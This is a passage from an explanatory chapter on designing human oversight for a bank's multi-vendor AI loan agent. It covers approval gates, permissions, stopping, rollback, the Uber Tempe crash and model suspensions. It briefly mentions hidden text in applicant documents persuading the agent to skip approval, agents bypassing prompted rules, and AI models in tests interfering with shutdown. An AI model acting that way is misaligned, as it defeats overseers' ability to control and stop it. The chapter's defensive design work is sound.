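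## Approving actions before they happen

An approval gate lets someone stop an action before it happens. The bank's engineer, by contrast, learned of the nurse's false zero two weeks after the refusal. The bank already has one approval gate, since a loan officer must review the recommendation before the bank issues a decision. But by then the agent has taken about 20 actions, and the officer can't reverse all of them. For example, if the agent has sent an applicant's passport scan to vendor D, overriding the recommendation won't bring the scan back.

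### From request to record

Say D's identity check has found no match for an applicant, and the agent wants to try again with more documents. A gate would handle this in six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks to send D a passport scan and three payslips. Nothing has left the bank yet.
2. **Selection.** A rule compares the request with the bank's policy. Names and addresses can go to D automatically, but documents need approval.
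3. **Display.** A reviewer sees the recipient, the four documents, the reason for sending them and a warning that the bank can't recall them.
4. **Decision.** The reviewer can approve, reject or edit the request, and removes the payslips because D only needs the passport.
5. **Release.** The software sends the passport scan and nothing else.
6. **Record.** The log stores the original request, what the reviewer saw, who decided and when, and what the software sent.

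An approval should release one exact version of a request and lapse if anything in that request changes. If the approval covers "a message to D" in general, the agent could change the message after the reviewer has read it.

Selection can be written as a function. In a slightly simplified form of the one in *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents,

*g*(*t*, *a*, *s*, *p*) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny},

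where *t* is the tool, *a* the details of the request, *s* the current state of the run and *p* the policy. "Prompt" means asking a person. The details matter because the same tool can send a postcode or a passport. The order of the rules matters too. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules come first, then allow rules, and a person gets whatever is left. A type of action that nobody thought of therefore goes to a person instead of straight through.

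### Four places for the gate

The bank could put this gate in several parts of the system, and a different company controls each one.

| Place | Who controls it | What it can see | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model, as an instruction to ask first | A trains the model; B and the bank write the instructions | The conversation and the agent's plan | The model overlooks the instruction, or text hidden in an applicant's document persuades it not to ask |
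| In the agent platform | B, with some settings left to the bank | Every action the agent requests through the platform | An automatic-approval setting, or any route to a tool that avoids B |
| At the tool | Whoever runs the tool, such as C or D | One request and the permissions that came with it | Another tool that does the same thing |
| At the resource acted on, such as the loan records | The bank, on E's servers | Every attempted change, but little about the reason | An administrator's account, or a wrong change made with valid permissions |

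Instructing the model to seek approval is the weakest of these methods. The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt.

An approval gate in the platform covers more than a gate at any single tool. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one for agents that write code to carry out their tasks. The platform scans the code for calls to sensitive tools, pauses if it finds one and resumes once someone approves. A company can also configure the gate to approve calls automatically, so the bank should check the setting rather than rely on B's description of the feature.

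An approval check is hardest to bypass at the loan records, because the bank's database can reject any change to an applicant's income that arrives without proof of approval, whichever vendor's software sent it. But a reviewer who sees only "income: 2,400 to 4,200" can't tell why the agent proposed the change. It is probably best to ask for approval in the platform, where the reviewer can see the context, and enforce it at the database.

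That doesn't work for documents sent to D, because D owns their destination. The bank's last chance to stop them is on its own servers, if it routes outgoing requests there. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, avoids much of the problem by restricting where agents can act. According to IMDA, agents built into products from MSD's vendors can by default act only within those products.

### Permissions and credentials

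The agent's permissions determine how many kinds of action need approval. If the agent can't delete files, nobody needs to review deletions. Software presents a credential, a digital key, with each request to prove what it is allowed to do. Withdrawing that credential is one way to stop an agent.

IMDA advises companies to give each agent its own identity and tie it to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, for a limited time, and should not be able to transfer them. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

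Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, applies these ideas to its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits. The agent receives only reference codes, never salaries or account numbers, so a malicious instruction can't make it reveal them. The loan bank could similarly issue a credential for each application that lets the agent read one file, request one score and write notes for an hour. This would stop the agent from opening other people's files, though it might still misjudge the applicant.

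Some tasks need more permissions than anyone expected. Progent, one of the systems reviewed in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), lets software reduce an agent's permissions automatically but requires separate approval to expand them. *Sapien* (2026) leaves people out of the process altogether. A language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work, and the system returns any forbidden request to the agent so that it can correct itself. This saves reviewers a lot of time, but if the policy wrongly forbids a necessary action and the agent keeps trying it, no person finds out. The bank could set an alert for repeated denials, which IMDA also suggests.

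Convenience pushes companies towards broader permissions. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that an agent ask once for all the permissions it will need for a workflow. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection to an outside tool once for a whole organisation. Both reduce interruptions, but the person agrees to a workflow or a connection before knowing what the agent will do with it.

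### Delegation to another vendor's agent

Authority is harder to trace when one vendor's agent gives part of the job to another vendor's agent. For example, D might replace its identity check with an agent that passes doubtful passports to an agent at a specialist firm. The bank gave its own agent permission to handle one application, but it has no contract with the specialist firm and may not know the firm exists.

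A cautious rule is that authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. The bank's agent may read the whole file, D's agent gets only the name and the passport scan, and the specialist's agent gets only the scan, and only for ten minutes. No agent could then hand over the payslips unless it had received them. This is hard to do with current systems. IMDA points out that they typically use fixed permissions and assume a single user, so they work poorly when agents act for several people or start other agents.

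Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this kind of cooperation. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an early version, was meant to let agents from different vendors work together without access to each other's internal state. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can also pause a task and ask for authorisation. If D's agent pauses, the bank's agent can pause too, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

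A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It does bar agents from assuming that a credential they obtain this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that. The companies have to settle the rest themselves. Otherwise, the bank may believe it approved one passport check while D treats the approval as valid for the whole application.

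A2A requests also have no field that names the operation. D's agent has to infer from ordinary text what the bank's agent is requesting, so a rule like "document checks need approval" has nothing definite to match. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, suggests adding a declaration of the intended operation. The receiving agent would treat it only as a limit on what the sender may do, since otherwise a sender could claim authority it doesn't have. AGNTCY also suggests tying credentials to a single task, but its software doesn't issue such credentials yet.

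Even a request that reaches the right company may not reach a person. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that a remote agent's request for human input goes to code on the caller's side, which supplies the answer. If an engineer at the bank wrote that code to always answer "yes", D's agent would presumably continue as though an officer had agreed.

### What the tool protocol requires

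The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, is more explicit about human consent. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD" always be a person who can deny a tool call. Software should also ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs before sending anything. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that developers can depart from for good reasons. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so B could leave out the confirmation screen without breaking a binding rule.

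Vendors can label their tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. A binding rule requires software to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the labels to decide automatically which actions need approval. If C labelled its score request "read-only" although every request left a mark on the applicant's credit history, this approach would let the agent make unlimited requests without approval. The bank would do better to label the tools itself.

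Vendors can now supply interactive screens along with their tools. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, anything a user does on such a screen goes through the same consent and logging as a direct tool call, so a button supplied by vendor D shouldn't bypass the bank's approval gate.

A credential could also state that an action needs approval. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) takes this approach, but it is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. The server that receives the credential or the software that coordinates the agents would still have to enforce the condition.

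### Sorting actions by risk

The bank can't ask a person to approve every action, so it has to decide which ones are worth an interruption, based mainly on severity, reversibility and uncertainty. The table shows how the bank might apply these criteria.

| Action | Severity if wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payslip | Low | Nothing to undo | Low | Automatic |
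| Add a note to the file | Low | Yes | Low | Automatic |
| Correct the recorded income when two payslips disagree | High | Yes, if someone notices | High | Approval |
| Request a second score from C | Moderate | No, if C records the request | Moderate | Approval |
| Send identity documents to D | High | No | Low | Approval |
| Delete a file | High | Perhaps not | Low | No permission |

**Reversibility** can change when data passes from one company to another. The bank can delete a note from its own records, but not a copy that B's platform has already sent to C. Sources also disagree about which actions can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts sending an email as recoverable and would let the agent send it and notify the user, while IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions. IMDA's view is safer for a bank that writes to people about their loans.

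**Uncertainty** is the hardest of the three to measure. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes gates that let actions through automatically in normal conditions and send them to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. A model can be confident and wrong, so the bank should also use signs that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as two documents that contradict each other or an action the agent has never taken before.

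Dayos, a software company featured in the Singapore framework, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though someone audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. Engineers handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent. This seems wise, because an engineer who does the work has to understand it.

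Broad categories can mix good actions with bad ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote rules in advance that allowed, prohibited or required approval for types of action. Three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went too far, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for them. Participants with such rules saw fewer requests about excessive actions but approved more of them, so being asked less often evidently didn't make them more careful. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

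This is also a reason to reject the suggestion in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to consider automating any type of action that users always approve. Those users may have approved the actions only because they had stopped reading.

### The checkpoints in Singapore's framework

IMDA describes four kinds of approval checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a high-risk field. At the bank, this would include changing an applicant's recorded income.
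- **Irreversible actions**, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work.
- **Limits set by users**, such as approval for any purchase above a chosen amount. A cautious loan officer might ask to see every document that goes to D.

IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For a complex plan, letting the reviewer edit it may be more useful than offering only "approve" and "reject". For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason for either answer, so that approving takes as much work as rejecting.

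Approvals can also last for different periods. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. If a later command looks suspicious, the software can prompt the user again, even if they have already approved that type of command. The loan bank could let an officer's permission to send documents to D last for one application, and ask the officer again if the recipient's address changed.

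The closest case to the loan system is at Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC. Its agents read tax documents and company reports and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. People check the work after the agents assess the income documents and again at the end. The earlier check would also help the loan bank, because an officer could correct a misread payslip before the agent based a recommendation on it.

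The accounts from Dayos, Tencent and OCBC describe sensible designs, but they don't report how many harmful actions the reviewers stopped.

### Staffing the gate

The number of reviewers the bank needs depends on how many actions the gate selects. It needs *Npt* / (60*h*) reviewers, where *N* is the number of actions the agent takes a month, *p* is the share the gate selects, *t* is the minutes each review takes, and *h* is the hours each reviewer works a month.

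At 3 minutes each, reviewing all 200,000 actions takes 10,000 hours a month, or about 67 people at 150 hours each. Reviewing 5% of them, an average of one approval per application, takes 500 hours, or between 3 and 4 people. Those hours are in addition to the 2,000 the loan officers already spend on the final recommendations.

Four reviewers would have 600 hours between them, which leaves some room for busy days. Each would approve or refuse about 120 requests a day. Anthropic's paid testers had almost stopped refusing dangerous commands after fewer than half that many. The bank might therefore want reviewers to alternate this work with other tasks.

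The other 190,000 actions go ahead without review. Their safety depends on whether the selection rule picks the right actions to review, whether permissions limit the damage, whether the vendors' components work as described, and whether the bank can detect and undo mistakes later.

The selection rule can matter more than the reviewers' skill. Suppose 200 of the 200,000 actions are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones they see. If the gate selected 5% of actions at random, reviewers would see about 10 of the 200 and stop 6. Better reviewers who caught 90% would stop 9. If a good rule sent 160 of the 200 to review, the original reviewers would stop 96. The other 104 would go ahead, 64 because reviewers approved them and 40 because the rule didn't select them.

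The bank could look for those 40 by checking a random sample of unreviewed actions, but it would probably miss them. A sample of 1,000 would take 50 hours to review and contain 0.2 of them on average. If the bank found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of unreviewed actions are harmful, which could still be 570 a month.

Companies may soon rely on selection even more. Mondaq reports that Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey told a London conference in September 2026 that he expected people to keep approving or helping to make important decisions in most live uses for another six to twelve months. Over two to three years, he expected more repeatable work to move to supervision, where people step in only when something looks wrong.

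### Small steps, summaries and silence

Reviewers can approve every step of a harmful sequence when each step looks reasonable on its own. For example, C might have no record of an applicant under her married name, so the agent tries her maiden name and then several spellings of it, until C returns a good score that belongs to someone else.

The remedy is to have the gate check earlier actions too. The bank could require approval for a second score request and prohibit a fourth. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes FORGE, a system whose rules can depend on earlier actions, including those of several agents. Limits on totals, such as Terminal 3's transfer ceiling, also stop many small actions from adding up to a large one. C can't easily apply such rules for the bank, because the Model Context Protocol has no session that links one tool call to the next. The bank has to keep the history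 itself, using the same identifier it uses to trace applications. The rules will still miss sequences that nobody foresaw, so reviewers should sometimes read an application's whole history.

The reviewer may also depend on a summary written by the agent. If the agent has confused two applicants, its explanation will probably sound as sensible as a correct one. The approval screen should therefore show the actual request, including the recipient, the documents and any values before and after the change. Ordinary software can put these details into a fixed format, which keeps the screen short without relying on the agent's summary. The agent's explanation can appear below, clearly labelled as the agent's. To check a disputed income figure, the reviewer also needs the payslip.

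If approval requests have a deadline, an action can go ahead because nobody answered in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, a request that nobody answers in time either ends or stays on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also allows the agent to "proceed with safe default", which is fine if the default is to do nothing. If B's platform instead approves anything that has waited thirty minutes, the bank will send the most unreviewed documents on the days when its staff are busiest.

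IMDA recommends denying actions by default when reviewers are unreachable. This prevents unwanted actions, but it can hurt an applicant who needs the loan by Friday to buy a house. The bank should pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer well before the deadline and tell the applicant about any delay. It also has to compare its vendors' time limits, because D's agent may time out after ten minutes while B's platform is still waiting. Before launch, the bank's engineers can send a harmless request through the gate, leave it unanswered and see what each vendor's software does.

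## Stopping, overriding and undoing

Even with approval gates, 190,000 of the agent's actions go ahead each month without review, and some of them will be harmful. Someone then has to stop those actions or repair the damage, which may take one click by a loan officer or a phone call to another company.

### Six ways to intervene

The bank has at least six ways to intervene in the AI system, and different people are in charge of them.

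| Intervention | What triggers it | Who decides | What it acts on | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One wrong recommendation | The loan officer | That recommendation | The officer's decision stands and the agent keeps working |
| Pause | Something odd, such as ten refusals in a row | Any officer or engineer on duty | The agent's current work | Files wait, and the agent can resume where it left off |
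| Stop | Signs of a fault that affects many files | The engineer on duty | The agent, or one component | No work until someone restarts it |
| Isolation | A fault or leak at one vendor | The engineer on duty | The connection to that vendor | The other components run without it |
| Rollback | A bad update or a batch of wrong actions | The head of lending for decisions, the engineers for software, a vendor for its own component | Data, actions or a component version | An earlier state, as far as anyone can restore it |
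| Return to manual work | An interruption longer than applicants can wait | The head of lending | The work itself | Officers assess applications without the agent |

A paused agent can resume quickly, but it may use old information. If it was paused on Friday with a credit score in memory, it could use that score on Monday even if the applicant repaid a debt over the weekend. After a full stop, the agent has to start each file again, which takes longer but brings in fresh data.

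Isolating a component can do harm if the remaining components don't handle its absence well. In the nurse's case, vendor B's platform entered a zero when vendor C's score didn't arrive in time. If the bank's engineers cut the connection to C without changing that setting, every applicant would get a score of zero.

Gaube and colleagues give two preconditions for a successful intervention. The overseer must be able to intervene, which takes permission, skill, willingness and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The intervention must also be feasible, given its effort, cost, urgency and the harm it could cause. Willingness is probably the weak point at the bank. An engineer on the evening shift may know how to pause the agent but hesitate, because the head of lending will ask why dozens of files were late.

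The bank can settle that question in advance with some arithmetic. Suppose an hour's pause delays about 60 files and costs €300, while the suspected fault would send €20,000 to the wrong account with no way to recover it. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 300 / 20,000, or 1.5%. Managers should therefore tell staff to pause the agent on fairly weak evidence. Restarting needs more caution because a hasty restart brings the fault back, so it makes sense to let many people pause the agent but only a few restart it.

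### Ten minutes to stop a payment

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect in time:

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>reach</sub> + *t*<sub>halt</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

The terms on the left are the times it takes someone to notice the problem, decide what to do, reach the right component and halt it. The term on the right is the time between the start of the fault and the harm.

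Say the bank also lets the agent prepare payments for approved loans. The bank's payment gateway, the software that sends the money, holds each payment for 10 minutes before releasing it. The agent enters the wrong account number for one payment. An officer notices after 4 minutes and takes 3 more to decide to stop the payment, which leaves 3 minutes to do so.

The officer could ask B to halt the agent and withdraw the payment. B needs 30 minutes, most of which the request spends waiting at B's support desk. The total is 4 + 3 + 30 = 37 minutes, which is 27 minutes after the money has left. A block at the bank's own gateway takes 1 minute to reach and apply, so the total is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 minutes, which is 2 minutes before the money leaves.

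B's slow stop still has some value if the fault continues. Suppose the agent prepares a payment with a wrong account number every 4 minutes. Seven go out before B acts in minute 37, and more would follow without B. With the gateway block in minute 8, none go out. The officer should apply the block first and then call B, because the agent is still producing wrong payments behind the block.

The bank also can't count on these times. If the officer is at lunch and notices after 7 minutes instead of 4, even the gateway block takes effect in minute 11, which is too late. The bank should plan for delays like this. It can shorten the first term with an automatic alert when an account number doesn't match the applicant's file, and the second with a written rule that any such mismatch means a block. It can also lengthen the time to harm. If the gateway held payments for an hour, even B's stop would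 take effect in time, and few borrowers would mind the wait. An approval gate removes the deadline, because the payment doesn't move until someone approves it.

Some actions happen too quickly for any overseer to stop. When the agent sends a passport scan to vendor D, the scan arrives within seconds, so the bank has to prevent that kind of mistake beforehand.

### What keeps running after a stop

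Suppose B halts the agent at 11:00 and B's dashboard shows "stopped". At noon the bank's mail system sends 40 refusal letters that the agent wrote that morning. The letters were already queued there, and B's stop doesn't reach that system. Payments in the gateway and requests waiting at D would go ahead for the same reason.

The agent's credentials may also still work, and any other program with a copy can use them until they expire or someone withdraws them. Even withdrawal can take time to take effect, because some services check only the expiry date and not whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. If the agent's credentials last for an hour, a forgotten program at B could keep changing loan records until noon.

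D's agent gets no notice of the stop. It has passed a doubtful passport to the specialist firm's agent, which finishes its check at 11:20 and returns the result. D's software tries to deliver that result to the bank's agent, fails, and retries every few minutes. When the bank restarts its own agent in the afternoon, the old result arrives and may be added to a file that an officer has since decided by hand.

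Stopping the agent doesn't recall copied data either. D has the passport scans, C has the applicants' names and addresses, and E has backups of everything on the bank's servers. If the bank stopped the agent for sending documents to the wrong recipients, those recipients still have them.

Gaube and colleagues write that to intervene effectively, people need to map how a system's developers and operators build and maintain it, including its data sources and supply chain. The bank can use such a map to list how to stop each component, who may do so, how long it takes and how to confirm that it worked. Confirmation should come from the bank's own records. If no new requests leave the bank's servers and no new entries appear in the loan files, the stop has probably worked, regardless of what B's dashboard shows.

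The engineers should first block the channels the bank controls, such as payments, letters and outgoing documents. They can then withdraw the agent's credentials, set its queues aside and ask the vendors to halt their own agents. They should keep the queues, because someone will need them to work out what went wrong. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to use controls outside the model.

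If the agent sent a payment just before the stop but never received confirmation, it may send the payment again when it restarts. The gateway can prevent this if every payment has a unique number and the gateway rejects any number it has already processed.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Rollback can apply to data, to actions or to a component's version, and success with one doesn't bring success with the others.

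The bank can undo changes to its data by restoring last night's copy, but this also erases correct work. The agent takes about 10,000 actions per working day, so if a fault begins at nine and someone notices six hours later, restoring the copy erases about 7,500 actions to remove perhaps 40 wrong ones, along with everything the officers did in that time. It is usually better to reverse the 40 individually. To do this, the bank needs a record of each value before and after the agent changed it, and a way to find whatever depended on the wrong value. If the agent recorded an income of 4,200 instead of 2,400, for example, correcting the figure does not reverse the approval that followed from it.

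Many actions can't be reversed, so the bank has to make up for them with new ones. After sending a mistaken refusal letter, it can reassess the applicant and send an apology with a new decision. It can ask another bank to return a misdirected payment, though the money may be gone. Suppose the engineer who traced the nurse's false zero finds a dozen more applicants with the same problem. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by then, and correcting the bank's records won't compensate them.

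The bank can return to an earlier version of A's model only if A still offers it, and to C's old formula only if C agrees. Reverting doesn't change decisions already made under the new version, so a bank that reverts A's model on Thursday still has to review the files from Monday to Wednesday. It should stop the fault before starting this review, or the agent may repeat the errors while the staff correct them.

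Wrong data may also have reached other companies. If the agent sent D a misspelt name, the bank has to send D the correction. It also has to ask D to confirm that it has replaced the old entry and told any firm it gave the name to. The bank's only direct check is to send a new request and look at the answer.

### When stopping is dangerous

A self-driving car that switches itself off on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. Stopping the agent can also cause harm with some loans, though on a smaller scale. For example, an applicant may be using a loan from the bank to replace two expensive ones. If the agent stops after the bank has paid off only one of them, the applicant may miss an instalment on the other. Another applicant could lose a house if the stop delays the money past a deadline.

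A system is in a safe state when it has halted and causes no further harm. For the loan system, this means meeting four conditions: no money, letters or documents leave the bank unless a person sends them; linked steps are either all complete or all cancelled; every unfinished file has a named person responsible for it; and applicants with a deadline have heard from the bank. Cutting the power would meet only part of the first condition, since letters and payments waiting elsewhere could still go out.

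The bank also needs people who can take over. If it takes 45 minutes to assess an application from scratch, the 2,000 hours a month that officers now spend on reviews would cover about 2,700 applications. The other 7,300 would have to wait. Officers who are out of practice would need longer. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand whose applications come first and when it will stop accepting new ones.

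Stopping only part of the system is often better than a complete halt. If A's model weighs credit scores wrongly, the agent could keep collecting documents and checking that files are complete, while officers make the assessments without a recommendation. That would save part of the 45 minutes. It only works if B's platform lets the bank switch off single functions, and some business platforms can only stop everything at once.

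A sudden stop can do harm, so engineers have a good reason to make stopping harder. Uber's engineers did so in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras, and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour.

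| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
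| 1.2 | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but misclassified her. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it changed her classification, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement as she walked across the road.

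Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking above a set limit. In an emergency, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the driver take over. If the permitted braking could then still prevent a collision, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Strangely, the driver got no alert when the second began, although she was supposed to use that time to take over.

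Volvo had enabled Uber to switch off the car's own emergency braking and collision warning whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies told the NTSB they did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the Volvo's brake module had no rule for which command to prioritize if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did not react, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But the NTSB agreed that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully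 replacing it.

That left only the driver to intervene. Uber required her to watch the road, with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings, and it had earlier removed the second person from its test cars.

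The alert was useless under the timing condition because it gave the driver 0.2 seconds to notice, decide and brake, which is too short for anyone. She could have stopped the car only by spotting the danger herself. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems active, allowed its own software to brake hard to soften an impact, put a second person back in the car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time.

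The bank could repeat this mistake in an ordinary integration project. Suppose A and B each supply a safeguard that can block a payment, and the safeguards sometimes send conflicting commands. An engineer switches one off to make the system run smoothly. Whoever approves that change should find out which harmful payments only the disabled safeguard would have blocked, and whether an officer could catch them within 10 minutes.

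### When a vendor stops the system

Vendors can also stop a component that the bank wants to keep. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, after eleven at night in Paris and Frankfurt, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

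Customers who used the model through another company also lost access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud service, which Anthropic had asked to revoke access for all users in all regions. Software that called the model received errors, and *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*, a guide for developers, warned that resending the request would not help. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant Copilot since the launch, apologised to users for the disruption.

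The main fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect, but it also had problems that week. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports 42 minutes of increased errors on 17 June, and Anthropic posted notices of two more incidents that day. The notices give no cause, so it is unclear whether customers who had switched from Fable 5 overloaded Opus 4.8.

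The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own services the next day, with the cloud companies to follow. McCann counts 19 days of suspension (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). The loan system would have received about 6,300 applications in that time. If it had depended on Fable 5 with no fallback, officers working by hand could have assessed about 1,700 of them, leaving a backlog of 4,600.

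Anthropic had also added a stricter filter against misuse in cyberattacks to the restored service, and it blocked more harmless coding requests than before. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user receives a notice. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the model had become worse. A bank whose agent writes code to read payslips could therefore have two models working on one application, and its officers would know only if B's platform passed on the notice.

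Some companies may not have known that they depended on the suspended model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to it. The article described this risk as especially important for systems that automatically adopt the newest model. A bank using such a system could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday without noticing and lost access to it on Friday.

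OpenAI gave much more warning to Cursor, a popular programming tool that SpaceX had bought. On 28 August 2026 it announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes this as the longest notice the contract provided. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models.

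OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, and added newer ones (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Developers kept the existing models throughout, but for three months they had to plan for losing them.

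IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. This fallback would have protected them from a dispute between the two companies, but not from a suspension like Fable 5's, which applied to the model itself.

A vendor may also withdraw one ability and leave the rest. Suppose A stopped its model from using tools while it investigated a security problem. The model could still summarise a payslip but couldn't request a score from C. The bank would have to check whether B's platform then stops cleanly or lets the model recommend a decision without a score.

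Ordinary faults are probably more common. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with Fable 5 for about four and a half hours because of a fault at the model's supplier. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 31%. Users could avoid the problem by switching to another model. The bank's officers could do the same only if the bank's engineers had connected one.

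The bank has several possible fallbacks, and each of them protects it against different interruptions.

| Fallback | Helps if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from A | A or a government suspends only the newest model | A has a general outage or ends the contract |
| The same model through another cloud company | One cloud company has an outage | The suspension applies to the model everywhere |
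| The bank's own account with A | A stops supplying B | A withdraws the model or refuses the bank |
| A model from another vendor | A withdraws entirely | The fault lies with B, C, D or E |
| Manual work | Any of these happen | The interruption outlasts the staff's capacity |

A model from another vendor offers the broadest protection of the four technical options, but it is also the most likely to behave differently. The bank can test the fallback in advance on its fixed set of 200 difficult applications. If A's model gets 190 right and the fallback only 170, the bank might use the fallback for straightforward applications and give the difficult ones to its officers. It would also have to tell the officers which model was in use that day, because they had learned to look for the mistakes A's model makes.

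## How law divides oversight duties among vendors and users

The people who oversee the loan agent depend on things that only vendors can supply, such as a switch for a single function on B's platform or C's explanation of a zero. Vendors may promise these in a contract, and in the EU the AI Act will also require some of them. The Act assigns duties by role. Broadly, the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign people to oversee it. The bank appears to be both provider and deployer, so it can pass few of these duties to anyone else.

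### Several components, one high-risk system

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives the example of credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

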